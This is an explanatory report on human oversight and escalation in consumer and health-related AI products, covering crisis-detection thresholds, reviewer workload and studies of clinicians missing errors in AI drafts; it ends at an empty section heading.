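# Human Oversight and Escalation in Consumer and Health-Related AI Products

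## What oversight and escalation mean in these products

Human oversight of an AI product means that people watch for cases where the product may hurt someone, and step in. The two main dangers in consumer and health-related products are that the software may give bad advice, such as a wrong dose, and that a user may already be in trouble, for example with chest pain or thoughts of suicide. Escalation means passing such a case from the software to a person or service with more competence or authority to act.

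Many people could come to need human oversight and escalation in these products. KFF (2026), a US health policy research organisation, polled adults in May 2026 and found that 29% use AI tools for health information at least monthly, up from about 17% two years earlier. OpenAI counts more than 300 million people a week who bring health questions to its chatbot (*Launching Health in ChatGPT*, 2026).

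*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) defines oversight as a deliberate activity. Someone must hold the role, train for it, be able to recognize when action is needed, and have the power to act. An employee who happens to read a worrying chat log does not meet this definition, nor does a reviewer who sees the danger but cannot reach the user.

### Who stands behind the product

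These products differ in many ways, but what matters most for escalation is whether anyone behind the software can take a case over.

General chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini answer questions about health as well as other subjects, and no clinician takes part in the conversation. OpenAI's health feature, launched for US users in July 2026, can draw on a person's medical records with their permission, and the company describes it as a way to support medical care, not replace it. Saltz and Leibowicz (2026), in *AI and Suicide Prevention*, a primer for the non-profit Partnership on AI, found that most of the large AI companies offer crisis-line numbers to users who mention suicide. Some messages may also go to a human review team. But as of winter 2026, they knew of no company that directly connected users at risk of suicide or self-harm with human support.

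Companion chatbots, such as Replika and the characters on Character.AI, offer a continuing relationship. *Companion chatbots* (California Legislature, 2025) defines them as systems that give human-like responses and can meet a user's social needs over many conversations. A user may tell such a chatbot things that no friend or doctor knows, so nobody else may be able to notice a crisis.

Wellness and coaching apps help with stress, habits or low mood, and some have a professional overseeing them. Grow Therapy, a US company that connects patients with therapists, offers an AI coach for use between sessions. Scult, Havlik and colleagues (2026), several of whom work for the company, describe the coach in *Scalable Oversight for AI in Mental Health*. The patient's therapist can read the conversations, receives an alert when one turns dangerous, and can switch the tool off.

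A clinic or health service may also run its own patient-facing assistant. The overview in *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* (2026) shows that supervision of these assistants varies widely. A physician must rate every reply from Alan Health's chatbot Mo within 15 minutes. Staff monitor all responses from Therabot, a therapy chatbot, and contact the patient if one is inappropriate. Hippocratic AI's agents, which do only low-risk, non-diagnostic tasks, pass patients on to nurses.

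Pharmacies and insurers use customer-service bots to answer questions about orders and opening hours, but sooner or later a customer mentions a symptom. California's definition of a companion chatbot excludes bots used only for customer service, and the people who commission these bots may never have thought about emergencies.

### The terms

| Term | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Provider | The company that develops an AI system and puts it on the market | A software firm builds a refill chatbot and sells it to pharmacies |
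| Deployer | The organisation that uses the system under its own authority | A pharmacy chain runs that chatbot on its website |
| Operator | In US state chatbot laws, the company that makes a chatbot available to users | A start-up offers a companion app to Californians |
| Human in the loop | A person reviews each output or decision before it takes effect | A nurse reads every drafted reply before the patient sees it |
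| Human on the loop | The system acts by itself while people watch its overall performance and step in on flagged cases | A chatbot answers patients directly and a nurse opens the flagged conversations |
| Escalation | Passing a case from the AI to a person or service with more competence or authority | A chatbot alerts the on-call pharmacist to a possible overdose |
| Handoff | The moment of transfer, including the information that goes with the case | The pharmacist accepts the case and receives a summary and a phone number |
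| Referral | Pointing the user to outside help without transferring the case | A chatbot shows the number of a crisis line |
| Sensitivity | The share of truly dangerous cases that a detector or reviewer flags | 90 of 100 dangerous conversations raise an alert: 90% |
| Specificity | The share of harmless cases that a detector or reviewer leaves alone | 950 of 1,000 harmless conversations raise no alert: 95% |

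Some of these words have competing meanings. In the European Commission's *Article 3*, the definitions article of the EU's AI Act, "operator" covers providers, deployers, importers, distributors and others. One company can also hold two roles. The Act treats anyone who has a system developed and puts it into service under their own name as a provider, so a pharmacy chain that commissions a chatbot and brands it as its own is probably both provider and deployer.

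*What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work* (2026) follows the researchers Baum and Laux in treating a human in the loop and a human on the loop as different in kind. A human in the loop helps produce the output, which would not exist without them. A human on the loop stands outside a process that would run anyway, and can stop or correct it. On this account, only the human on the loop is doing oversight in the proper sense.

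Ordinary usage is looser than the strict definition. The clinical feasibility study calls Hippocratic AI's arrangement a human-in-the-loop system, although a nurse who receives only the cases the software passes on is, strictly, on the loop. The physician who rates Mo's replies is also on the loop if the patient can read a reply before the physician rates it. Readers can test a company's claim to have a human in the loop by asking whether anything reaches the user before that human has seen it.

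Referral and handoff are also easy to confuse, but the difference can determine whether a person gets help. In what clinicians call a warm handoff, one professional directly connects a patient with the next. Saltz and Leibowicz cite research in which warm handoffs worked significantly better than electronic referrals for adolescents with depression and anxiety. Human professionals made those handoffs, though, and participants in a March 2026 Partnership on AI workshop regarded the chatbot equivalent as largely unsolved. Partnership on AI's *How AI Companies are Handling Suicide and Self-Harm Today* lists as an open problem that some users would rather keep talking to the AI than be handed off.

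Sensitivity trades off against specificity, because a detector that flags more conversations catches more dangerous ones but also more harmless ones. *User Experience and Early Clinical Outcomes of a Mental Wellness Chatbot* reports a small trial in which detection was deliberately set to high sensitivity. About 8% of participants triggered at least one alert. Clinicians reviewed every alert, and none met the threshold for a phone call. The trial excluded higher-risk users, such as people with suicidal thoughts, so it is a poor guide to how many alerts clinicians would have to review, or how many dangerous conversations would be missed, in a riskier group.

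### One escalation, step by step

In a hypothetical case, Ruth, who is 61, opens the chatbot on her pharmacy's website on a Sunday evening and asks whether her blood pressure tablets are ready. The chatbot tells her they will be ready on Monday. She thanks it and adds that she has had some chest pain since lunch. A software firm built the chatbot, and the pharmacy chain runs it.

The first step is detecting that Ruth's second message is different from her first. In Grow Therapy's tool, a separate language model reads every client message alongside the model that writes the reply, and checks for medical emergencies as well as suicidal thoughts. A refill chatbot may have no such detector. The firm is responsible for whether the detector works, and the pharmacy for finding out whether there is one. Even some medical products lack one. The trial protocol *Effect of an artificial intelligence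 health education accurately linking system on self-management* describes a chatbot for heart patients that has no real-time alerts. Staff read the logs daily, and they tell patients in advance to seek emergency care for chest pain. Patients' safety in an emergency depends mostly on that warning, because a log review on Monday would come too late for someone like Ruth.

The chatbot's reply is the only help certain to reach her within seconds. It should drop the refill, tell her to call the emergency number now, and not guess at the cause. *Patient-initiated conversational AI between appointments in breast cancer care*, a clinical perspective from another field, gives the general rule that new or worsening symptoms need a route back to accountable assessment and that definitive reassurance is the wrong response. The pharmacy should approve the wording beforehand, and the firm should make sure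 it appears. The reply fails if it reassures her or promises a call from a pharmacist when none is on duty.

The case then needs a destination, such as an on-call pharmacist or a nurse line. The pharmacy decides where to route it, and the obvious failure is a queue that nobody reads on Sundays. Written plans tend to give little detail about this step. *AI-Enabled First-Response Support After Sexual and Gender-Based Violence*, a scoping review, found that its sources widely supported escalation, but none set it out as a testable procedure with triggers, time limits, a fallback and a plan for failure. Ruth's pharmacy would need all of these. For example, if the pharmacist does not accept the alert within two minutes, it could go to a 24-hour nurse line.

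Suppose the alert reaches Dan, the on-call pharmacist, who can judge the case only from the information he sees. *DxDirector*, which presents a research system for diagnosis, describes a handoff that would suit him. The AI stops, sends the clinician a short card with the complaint, the latest facts and the rule that triggered the alert, and waits until the clinician acknowledges the case. Dan is responsible for his judgement, and the pharmacy is responsible for his training and workload. He may dismiss the alert because the last thirty were about heartburn, or he may lack the competence to decide. For emergency departments, *An Evidence-Based Framework for Patient-Facing Artificial Intelligence Integration in the Emergency Department* gives the final decision on urgency to a licensed triage nurse, and a pharmacist should probably not talk anyone out of calling an ambulance.

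Dan's task is simple if he has the means. He phones Ruth and asks whether she has called for help, and if she has not, he gets help for her. The pharmacy has her number and address on file, which an anonymous app does not. Dan is responsible for phoning her, and the pharmacy is responsible for giving him the authority to send an ambulance if she does not answer. Gaube and colleagues warn that making people responsible for preventing harm without giving them the agency to do so creates an illusion of human control.

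Nobody is responsible for follow-up by default, so the pharmacy has to name someone. On Monday that person should find out whether Ruth got care and whether she has her tablets, because the interrupted refill could leave her without them. Grow Therapy gives part of this task to the treating therapist, who decides after a safety pause whether the client may use the coach again.

The firm's software should record the messages, the alert and the times, and the pharmacy should add who accepted the case, what he did and what the outcome was. Without the outcome, the pharmacy can count its alerts but can't tell whether they helped. It is worse if the detector misses Ruth's message, because then there is no alert, no review and no sign of the failure in the log. Grow Therapy's clinicians also read a random sample of conversations that raised no flag, to look for such misses.

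### Three jobs under one name

"Human oversight" covers three jobs in Ruth's case: checking single outputs, rescuing single users, and watching the whole system over time.

Checking outputs and rescuing users are different tasks, and a situation can easily call for one without the other. Ruth might get a flawless reply from the chatbot, one that any reviewer would pass, and still sit at home hoping that the pain goes away. A chatbot that gives someone the wrong interval between doses needs correcting even though nobody is in crisis yet. Gaube and colleagues draw a similar line between error detection, in which a person spots a bad output and decides whether to override it, and handover, in which a person takes over because the AI has failed or reached the limit of its competence.

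Overseeing the whole system takes different data, and usually different people, than reviewing individual cases. Gaube and colleagues call this systemic oversight, in which staff look at many cases together and then retrain the AI or redesign the work around it. They add a compliance layer for legal and contractual duties. Scult and colleagues give an example of systemic oversight at Grow Therapy, where clinicians reviewing conversations found that the safety system was sending people with panic-like symptoms to crisis resources unnecessarily, and the company adjusted the threshold. Any one of those alerts could have passed for reasonable caution, so the pattern was visible only across many of them.

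*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) describes a drawback to each form of human oversight. People who must approve every output start rubber-stamping as the volume rises. People who watch for exceptions become less vigilant over time. People who only set goals and review totals, a position the book calls "over the loop", notice harm to an individual late. The book recommends combining the three according to the stakes. A company that does one of these jobs well may still be doing nothing about the other two.

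### What each kind of evidence can show

In experiments on reviewers, researchers give people AI outputs with known errors and count how many they catch. This is the cleanest test of output checking because the researchers know the right answers. It is a weaker guide to how reviewers perform on night shifts where a real error turns up once a month, and it hardly tests the rescue of users.

Researchers can compare chatbots under the same conditions by sending them scripted messages from simulated users and scoring the replies. These tests cannot show whether a frightened person would have called the number on the screen. The results also go out of date quickly. Saltz and Leibowicz note that by the time a study appears, the company may have fixed the faults and new ones may have emerged.

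Clinical studies can measure what happens to real patients, though usually under closer supervision than an ordinary service would provide. They can also miss rare harms. If a study of 300 patients records no serious harm, the true rate could still be as high as about 1 in 100 at 95% confidence, which would be intolerable in a product with millions of users.

Operating records come from real use at full scale, but *Generating Real‐World Evidence From AI Deployed in Health Systems* (Poursoltan, Boussina and colleagues, 2026) explains that they are easy to misread. If clinicians seldom edit an AI's drafts, the drafts may be good or the clinicians may not be reading them. If staff act on a warning and prevent the harm, the warning can look like a false alarm afterwards. Human judgement is also an unreliable standard for comparison. In one study of AI that extracted hospital quality measures,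 human error accounted for nearly half of the disagreements between the AI and the human reviewers. To find out whether a workflow improves outcomes, the paper recommends randomisation where feasible and other methods of causal inference elsewhere. Companies that publish their own figures also choose which ones to publish.

Accounts of failures in court filings, inquiries and the press show that a particular step can fail, and often how. They don't show how often it fails, and a lawsuit presents one side's version. Legal texts establish what a company must do or report, but not whether it complies or whether anyone is safer as a result. From July 2027, California will require operators of companion chatbots to report how many crisis referrals they issued in the previous year. That figure will count notices shown on a screen, so a company could report a large number without knowing whether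 any user called.

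## The theory of effective oversight and alarm thresholds

A reviewer's ability to notice and stop a danger depends on how the company arranges the job and on how rare danger is among users. Because danger is rare, even an accurate detector mostly flags people who are fine, and someone has to decide how many false alarms to accept for each rescue.

### What makes a check more than nominal

*On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues, 2024) takes the purpose of oversight to be reducing risk, and defines an overseer as effective if and only if she meets four conditions. She needs causal power, which is the ability to make a relevant difference to the system or its effects. She needs epistemic access, which is enough knowledge of the situation to see the risk and know what would avert it. She needs self-control, so that she can stay attentive, choose an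 action and carry it through. She also needs fitting intentions, which means she must want to reduce the risk.

The requirement of causal power rules out "pseudo-options", such as a stop button that doesn't work or an objection that management ignores by default. Competence contributes to the other four conditions, so it is not counted as a fifth. A competent person is more likely to know what is wrong and to act on it. Lack of time also affects oversight through these conditions, by limiting what a person can find out and sometimes what she can do.

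Philosophers commonly require the first three conditions for moral responsibility, so Sterz and colleagues describe an effective overseer as someone who is morally responsible and has fitting intentions. A company therefore can't fairly blame a reviewer for harm it never gave them the means to prevent. Reviewers seem to feel this too. In *Don't blame me* (2026), a study built around a drone crash, participants who had no meaningful choice felt less knowledgeable and saw a weaker causal link between themselves and the crash.

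Suppose that Maya, a clinician, approves AI-drafted replies to patients' questions. She gets through 200 an hour, or one every 18 seconds. At about 240 words a minute, she can read some 70 words in that time, and the question and the draft together may well be longer. One draft tells a man with back pain that he can take ibuprofen. This is reasonable advice for most people, but he has kidney disease, and the drug could make it worse.

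In theory, Maya has causal power, since no reply goes out until she clicks. But if she rejects a draft, she has to spend five minutes writing a new one, enough time to approve 16 others. Sterz and colleagues would call rejecting a draft a real but unattractive option.

Maya's epistemic access is much worse. Gaube and colleagues treat monitoring as a search for signals, in which the relevant information must be available and the person must notice it and interpret it correctly. The man's diagnosis is in his medical record, which Maya has no time to open. Nothing on her screen looks wrong, so her expertise doesn't help her.

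The reviewer's attention will also suffer. After three hours she has approved 600 messages, nearly all of them fine, and people have good reason to look elsewhere when a system is reliable. Sterz and colleagues borrow the term "learned carelessness" for the way people learn to stop checking after a long run without bad consequences. Her employer may also undermine her intentions. Gaube and colleagues warn about productivity targets that reward rapid acceptance. Requiring her to file a report whenever she overrides the AI could have the same effect, because approving would then always be less work.

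In *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, Baum and Laux (2026) compare a human in the loop, such as Maya, to a gate, and a human on the loop to a switch. They argue that clicking "approve" without real judgement does not make someone an overseer, and that a well-prepared human on the loop may protect people better than a perfunctory one in the loop. However, the human on the loop has to act in time. A reviewer who reads yesterday's logs can change how the system behaves tomorrow, and may still be able to phone the patient, but she can't change a decision that has already taken effect.

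The clinic could limit Maya to 20 messages an hour. She would then have three minutes for each, enough to open the record, but the clinic would need ten clinicians to do the same work. Sterz and colleagues suggest another remedy, in which software preselects the outputs that need a person. They also discuss having reviewers form their own view before they see the AI's answer, because the answer anchors their judgment and draws their attention to whatever agrees with it. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) extends the four conditions to the design of the job, which should give the overseer mastery of the system, some autonomy, a stimulating task and a role she identifies with.

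Sterz and colleagues deliberately leave words like "sufficient" vague in their four conditions, because different settings need different amounts of knowledge and power. The clinic therefore can't use the conditions to determine whether three minutes is enough. Gaube and colleagues judge oversight by whether it makes harm less likely and less severe. That is the better test of a running service, but it requires outcome data that the clinic may not have. The four conditions are most useful before a service starts, for recognising that an arrangement like Maya's can't work.

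### The arithmetic of rare events

Preselection would make Maya's job possible, but she would then depend on the selection software. Suicide risk among the users of a general chatbot shows how hard that selection is. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimated that around 0.15% of users active in a given week have conversations with explicit indicators of potential suicidal planning or intent. The company called this an initial estimate that may change substantially, because such conversations are rare and hard to detect, and small differences in measurement can shift the figure a lot.

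A smaller service with 100,000 weekly users and the same rate would have 150 users at risk. A detector with 90% sensitivity and 99% specificity would flag 135 of them and miss 15. It would also flag 1% of the other 99,850 users, or about 999 people, so only 12% of the 1,134 flags would be correct. If a reviewer spent six minutes on each flag, the service would need about 113 hours of review a week.

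| | 99% specificity | 99.9% specificity |
|---|---|---|
| Correct flags | 135 | 135 |
| False flags | about 999 | about 100 |
| Share of flags that are correct | 12% | 57% |
| Weekly review time | 113 hours | 23 hours |

Raising specificity from 99% to 99.9% removes nine out of ten false alarms. Since nearly all users are harmless cases, the false-alarm rate among them determines most of the workload.

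Before any flag, the odds that a user is at risk are 150 to 99,850, or about 1 to 666. A flag is 90 times as likely for a user at risk (90%) as for anyone else (1%), so it multiplies the odds by 90, raising them to about 90 to 666. The flag is strong evidence, but the user is still probably not at risk. OpenAI makes the same point with a disease that affects one person in 10,000, for which even a highly accurate test may flag more healthy people than sick ones.

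For the same reason, a developer's test results can mislead a buyer. *Training an AI Chatbot to Manage Health in Underserved Populations* reports that 98% of a crisis detector's flags were correct, but 104 of the 178 utterances in the test set (58%) were crises. The detector caught 83% of the crises and wrongly flagged 3% of the other utterances. Among the 100,000 users above, a detector with the same rates would produce about 125 correct flags and 3,000 false ones, so only 4% of its flags would be correct. A buyer should therefore ask for the detector's sensitivity and specificity, and use them with the expected rate of danger among its own users to calculate the share of flags that would be correct.

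The buyer should also ask whether the specificity is measured per user or per message. The calculation above counts users per week, but many detectors read each message separately. If a harmless user sends 50 messages a week, the detector has 99% specificity per message, and its errors are independent, the chance of at least one false flag is 1 − 0.99^50, or about 39%. Real errors are probably not independent, because someone who writes crime fiction will set off the detector repeatedly, but per-message specificity still needs to be far higher than per-user specificity.

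Crisis detectors can perform well in practice. *Natural language processing system for rapid detection and intervention* describes a detector for crisis messages in a US telehealth network. Over one month and 102,471 messages, it had a sensitivity of 98%, and 66% of its flags were correct. Its specificity must have been above 99% unless more than about 2% of the messages were crises. But the patients were writing to a health service, and the definition of a crisis included domestic violence and self-harm as well as thoughts of suicide or of killing someone, so developers of a general chatbot should not expect the same share of flags to be correct.

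Human reviewers can filter out false flags, but they will also dismiss some true ones. If they recognise 90% of the dangerous cases they see, about 122 of the 150 people get through both stages, because the detector missed 15 and the reviewers dismissed 13 or 14. The remaining flags are much more reliable. If the reviewers also dismiss 95% of the false flags, about 50 false alarms are left, and 71% of the cases they pass on are real. The service will be able to reach fewer than 122 people, because some of them will have left no phone number.

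The calculation assumes that reviewers recognise 90% of true cases. Frequent false alarms could lower that rate, so a more sensitive detector may save fewer people than a less sensitive one that raises fewer false alarms. At 99% specificity, about seven of every eight flags are false, and *Suicide risk assessment tools and prediction models* warns that high false-positive rates could cause alarm fatigue in clinical practice. If tired reviewers recognised only 60% of true cases, the service would reach 81 people. With a detector that catches only 80% of dangerous cases but has 99.9% specificity, it would reach 108 if the lighter load kept reviewers at 90%.

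The right answer is also not always clear. When OpenAI asked clinicians to rate chatbot replies in sensitive conversations, the clinicians agreed with each other 71–77% of the time. They were rating the replies, not the users' risk, but their disagreement is still a reason for some doubt about any sensitivity figure measured against one expert's judgement.

The largest products could need thousands of full-time reviewers. NPR's *She told no one about her agony except ChatGPT* applied OpenAI's 0.15% to 900 million users to get more than 1.35 million people a week. If the assumed detector had 99% specificity, reviewing its flags would take about a million hours a week, or the work of about 25,000 full-time reviewers. At 99.9% specificity, it would take about 5,000 reviewers.

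### Where to set the threshold

Detectors usually give each conversation a score, and someone has to choose the score that triggers an alarm. Decision theory supplies a rule. Let p be the probability that the user is in danger, L_false the cost of a false alarm and L_miss the cost of a miss. If the company escalates, it does so needlessly with probability 1 − p, so the expected cost is (1 − p) × L_false. If it does nothing, the expected cost is p × L_miss. Escalating is the better choice when

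p × L_miss > (1 − p) × L_false

and solving for p gives the threshold:

p > L_false / (L_false + L_miss)

If a miss is 50 times as bad as a false alarm, the threshold is 1/51, or about 2%, so a reviewer should open a conversation even when there is a 98% chance the user is fine. By this standard, the detector whose flags are 12% correct is well worth having. With OpenAI's 0.15% as the starting estimate, a sign of danger raises a user's estimated risk to about 2% if it is about 13 times as common among people at risk as among others.

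The rule applies to each case separately. A batch of flags that is 12% correct may include weak ones with only a 1% chance of being real, and the company should leave those out. The rule also requires accurate probabilities. If half of a detector's training examples were crises, a score of 0.9 does not mean a 90% chance of danger in a service where one user in 667 is at risk. The company has to check the scores against what reviewers find in its own traffic.

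Any alarm threshold implies a ratio between how bad a miss is and how bad a false alarm is, even if nobody has thought about it. A company that waits until danger is 50% likely treats a miss as no worse than a false alarm, while one that acts at 10% treats a miss as nine times as bad. Some will object that nobody can put a value on a death, but writing the ratio down at least allows clinicians and users to dispute it.

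The simple formula also holds only if escalation always prevents the harm. If it works in only a fraction e of true cases, the benefit shrinks and the threshold becomes L_false / (L_false + e × L_miss). If L_miss is 50 times L_false and the intervention works one time in five, the threshold rises from 2% to 9%. Health systems already do something similar. According to *Empirical evaluation of internal validation methods for prediction in large-scale clinical data*, they consider their capacity and the intervention's effectiveness, as well as accuracy, when choosing thresholds for suicide prediction.

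*Suicide risk assessment tools and prediction models* cites an economic study of US primary care in which the more expensive of two interventions needed more reliable flags to be cost-effective. For a safety-planning and telephone intervention, at least 0.8% of flagged patients had to be people who would attempt suicide, compared with 1.7% for cognitive behavioural therapy, which takes more resources. Both figures are averages over everyone flagged, so they are not directly comparable with the threshold for a single case.

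A threshold that is too high can miss most of the people it is meant to find. *Predicting suicide death among veterans after psychiatric hospitalization using transformer based models* tested one model at several cut-offs. Flagging the 5% of patients with the highest scores captured 34–45% of later suicide deaths, depending on the period, and flagging the top 20% captured 79–91%. For deaths within 180 days, flagging the larger group reduced the share of correct flags from 1.6% to 0.8%. A meta-analysis, *Machine learning algorithms and their predictive accuracy for suicide and self-harm*, found the same pattern across many algorithms, with sensitivity generally below 50% and specificity above 90%. These models forecast events from patients' data, which is harder than recognising an explicit statement in a chat, so a chatbot's detector could do better, but lowering its threshold would still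 raise more false alarms as it caught more people at risk.

### Tiers of response

A false alarm can do almost no harm or serious harm, depending on how the company responds, so one threshold can't suit every response. The table sets the harm from a miss at 1,000 units. The other harm values are invented for illustration.

| Response | Cost of a false alarm | Threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Show a hotline message | 1 | 0.1% |
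| Have a trained person read the conversation | 20 | 2% |
| Call a relative | 50 | 5% |
| Call the police | 500 | 33% |

An unnecessary hotline message takes a few seconds of the user's time. A call to a relative reveals something private, and the relative may be the person the user is afraid of. A police visit can terrify someone who was never in danger, and may end in injury or detention. It can also harm someone who is in danger. The formula leaves out this harm, so the true threshold for calling the police is probably higher than the table suggests.

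The table's threshold for a hotline message is below the 0.15% base rate, which would seem to justify showing the message to everybody, but only if the message works. Holly Wilcox, who directs a suicide prevention centre at Johns Hopkins, told NPR that people who intend to die by suicide need to be connected to a trained human who can get them into care, and that these tools do not do this. If the message helps only one in 20 of the people who need it, its threshold rises to 2%. A permanent link to crisis services and a message when the user shows signs of distress would fit these numbers better than a warning in every conversation.

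The tiers also work as a sequence, because the less drastic steps provide information for deciding whether to take the more drastic ones. A reviewer who reads a conversation with a 3% chance of danger may end up almost certain whether the user is writing a short story. The decision to take each step must be based on the probability of the danger that the step is meant to avert. Someone can have thoughts of suicide without being in immediate danger, so a high probability of suicidal thoughts does not justify sending the police.

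In *Artificial Intelligence for Management of Major Depression*, Alemi, Wojtusiak and colleagues (2025) describe a planned three-tier referral system for a chatbot that advises patients on antidepressants. The chatbot would refer patients in an active crisis to a crisis line and those at elevated risk to a supporter who helps with their safety plan. The rest would get no referral. The software counts the risk factors in what a patient says, and a threshold of more than three separated low-risk from higher-risk cases almost perfectly. However, the test used only 66 dialogues and case descriptions, all from books for training clinicians, and Alemi and colleagues acknowledge that real patients are vaguer.

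Predicted risk is an unreliable basis for sorting people. *Suicide Risk Assessments Understood as Medical Rituals* cites meta-analyses in which nearly half of the patients who later died by suicide had earlier been rated low risk. Guidelines in England, Australia and New Zealand now advise clinicians against using such assessments to predict suicide. A chatbot's tiers should therefore depend on what the user is saying now and what help would suit them. The lowest tier should still offer some help, and any new message should be able to move the user to a higher tier.

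### What the handoff note must contain

A reviewer who takes over a case can know only what the system passes on. *Human Oversight-by-Design for Accessible Generative IUIs* (Jerry, Moreno and Martínez, 2026) proposes rules for AI-written medication instructions. If a text fails an automatic check, the system sends it to a human before release and records which signals triggered the review, which passages they concern and which role has to resolve the case. Jerry and colleagues built the pipeline but did not test it with users, so their choice of what to record is a reasoned proposal.

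An alert should give the person who receives it enough information to act. When a customer tells a pharmacy's chatbot that she has chest pain, the note to the on-call pharmacist should quote her message and give the time she sent it, because an AI summary could turn "some chest pain since lunch" into "discomfort". The note should also include what the chatbot has already advised, whether she has replied since, and her phone number, address and list of medicines. It should set a deadline for the pharmacist and name the person who takes the case if he misses it.

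If Dan sees the detector's score at all, it should come at the end, after he has read Ruth's words and formed a view. Seeing first that the software rated her at 4% could anchor his judgment.

### Deadlines and staffing

Because flags also arrive at night and at weekends, the example needs more than the three full-time employees who could cover 113 hours of review a week. Keeping one reviewer on duty for all 168 hours of the week takes more than four people working 40 hours each.

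One reviewer on duty is also too few. About 6.7 flags arrive in an average hour, and a reviewer can handle ten. In the simplest queueing model, with random arrivals and varying review times, the average flag waits about 12 minutes for a single reviewer and under a minute when two are on duty. If arrivals double on a busy evening, a single reviewer falls behind by more than three cases an hour and can't catch up until the rush ends. Reviewers need idle time to meet a short deadline, though a manager may see being idle a third of the time as wasteful.

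Deadlines should match the tiers, with minutes for a possible emergency and perhaps a day for a doubtful reply about vitamins. Sorting alone can greatly shorten delays. In the telehealth network, the daily median time before a crisis specialist triaged a message fell from nine hours to between 8 and 13 minutes after the detector went live. But Milne, McCabe and Calvo (2019), in *Improving Moderator Responsiveness in Online Peer Support Through Automated Triage*, note that as online communities grow, moderators have more work and become more likely to overlook people at risk.

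A company can estimate its workload before launch by running the detector silently, logging its flags without acting on them. Poursoltan and colleagues recommend this for predictive models in hospitals, to show how many alerts to expect. If the silent run involves live users, someone still has to read the most serious flags, because the company can't ignore a real emergency. After launch, the most important measures are missed escalations, delayed escalations and the human work that remains. If reviews regularly miss their deadline, the company has to hire more reviewers, improve the detector or restrict what the product does. It could also raise the threshold, but then it should admit that it is accepting more misses.

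### When nobody is available

Baum and Laux's distinction between a gate and a switch also matters when the reviewer is absent, because a gate holds the reply while a switch lets the system carry on unsupervised. Holding the reply is the right default for advice on a dose, since the patient can usually ask a pharmacist in the morning, but the wrong one for someone who has just written that she wants to die, because she would get no answer.

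Alemi and colleagues plan to close their chatbot whenever no trained monitor is available. Before starting, patients would name a monitor, such as a relative or friend, and agree that this person may call for help. Clinicians in training would volunteer for patients who have nobody to name. None of this existed when they published the plan, and they say they don't yet know whether they can find enough monitors. Closing is reasonable for a tool that takes a medical history, because the interview can wait, but closing a companion chatbot could cut someone off in the middle of a crisis.

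For such a product, a better fallback is to stop the ordinary conversation and keep the safety functions running. The chatbot gives the crisis or emergency number and keeps answering in wording that clinicians have approved. The system tries a backup reviewer, then an outside service that is open all night and has agreed to take these cases, and it keeps the case open until a person accepts it. The chatbot must tell the user that no person is reading the conversation yet, because someone who believes help is on the way may not call for it.

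## Experiments on whether human reviewers catch AI errors

A reviewer who is on duty and has time to read can still miss a dangerous answer. In the experiment closest to Maya's job of approving drafted replies, doctors missed about two thirds of the planted errors.

### Watching for rare events

This research began during the Second World War, when the British psychologist Norman Mackworth investigated why radar operators missed signals late in a shift. He had volunteers watch a pointer that moved round a blank dial in small regular jumps and press a key whenever it made an occasional double jump. After half an hour they missed more of the double jumps, although these were as easy to see as before. Psychologists call this decline the vigilance decrement.

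Mackworth's volunteers had no machine to help them. When people do have one, they may stop looking for themselves. *Black Box Warning*, an article on AI in infectious disease medicine, recounts that autopilots did not eliminate crashes, partly because imperfect guidance made crews complacent. This is automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output when one's own judgement or other evidence should have overruled it.

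*The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Green, 2021) distinguishes omission errors from commission errors. In an omission error, a person fails to act because the system raised no alert, as when a pharmacist assumes that nobody is ill because there are no alerts in the queue. In a commission error, a person follows the system's wrong advice despite evidence against it. *Black Box Warning* cites a study of commission errors in which clinicians accepted a computer's false diagnosis of atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat, in a quarter of cases. Some patients then took drugs they did not need.

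### Doctors checking drafted replies

Biro and colleagues (2025) asked 20 primary care doctors in the Baltimore–Washington area to review and edit AI-drafted replies to fictitious patients. Each doctor received 18 drafts, four of which contained a serious error, according to Medical Economics' *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages*. One draft misspelt the name of a medicine, and another gave outdated advice on COVID-19 vaccination. A third missed urgent signs of a possible blood clot. The fourth described a child's diabetic ketoacidosis, a life-threatening complication of diabetes, as a stomach bug.

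In PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses*, 20 doctors reviewed AI drafts, including four with errors. On average, a doctor missed the errors in two thirds of the faulty drafts. At least 13 doctors (65%) missed each error, and only one corrected all four. Between 35% and 45% sent each faulty draft unchanged, so at least 20% must have edited it and still left the error in. A clinic therefore can't treat an edit as proof that a doctor checked the draft. Afterwards, 90% of the doctors said they trusted the AI's performance.

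This was a small simulation, and no group wrote replies without AI, so it can't show whether the drafts made care worse than usual. It may also overstate how well doctors catch errors in practice, because Biro and colleagues note that complacency grows with a system's reliability, and a good drafting tool would make far fewer errors than four in 18.

Some products may well make errors that often. *One note in three* (2026) audited three commercial AI scribes, which draft a clinical note from a recorded consultation. It found at least one failure in 31.3% of 565 notes, although AI models rather than clinicians did most of the checking.

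Other studies of drafts suggest that the way a clinician edits also matters. In *Editing with AI* (2025), Sharma, Ramjee and colleagues had nine eye doctors answer 144 questions about cataract surgery. The doctors wrote some answers from scratch, edited AI drafts themselves for others, and told the AI what to change for the rest. Instructing the AI took less effort than editing directly, but it was less precise and introduced errors. Dartmouth's *AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time When Writing to Patients* (2026) reports, from a study of 146,000 conversations between patients and their doctors, that bad drafts can also use up the time they were meant to save. Because fixing a draft takes time, a busy reviewer has a reason to approve a doubtful one.

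Hospitals often measure how much clinicians edit AI drafts, because the software already records it. Poursoltan and colleagues warned that few edits may mean either good drafts or careless review, and a pilot at NYU Langone Health in New York seems to have produced careless review. Becker's Hospital Review's *How NYU Langone is combating ‘automation bias’* describes a tool that summarised hospital stays for 100 admissions. Junior doctors edited a smaller share of the AI's summaries than of the summaries doctors had written, but the senior doctors who reviewed the notes found more inaccuracies in the AI's.

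Human review can work much better than this. *For the record*, a review of voice technology in clinical documentation, cites research in which human review reduced clinically significant errors in speech-recognition notes from 63.6% to 7.8%. This is probably because the reviewer can compare the transcript with something, such as the recording or her memory of what she said. Maya has nothing to compare with unless she opens the patient's record or works out the answer herself.

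### When the AI suggests the wrong diagnosis

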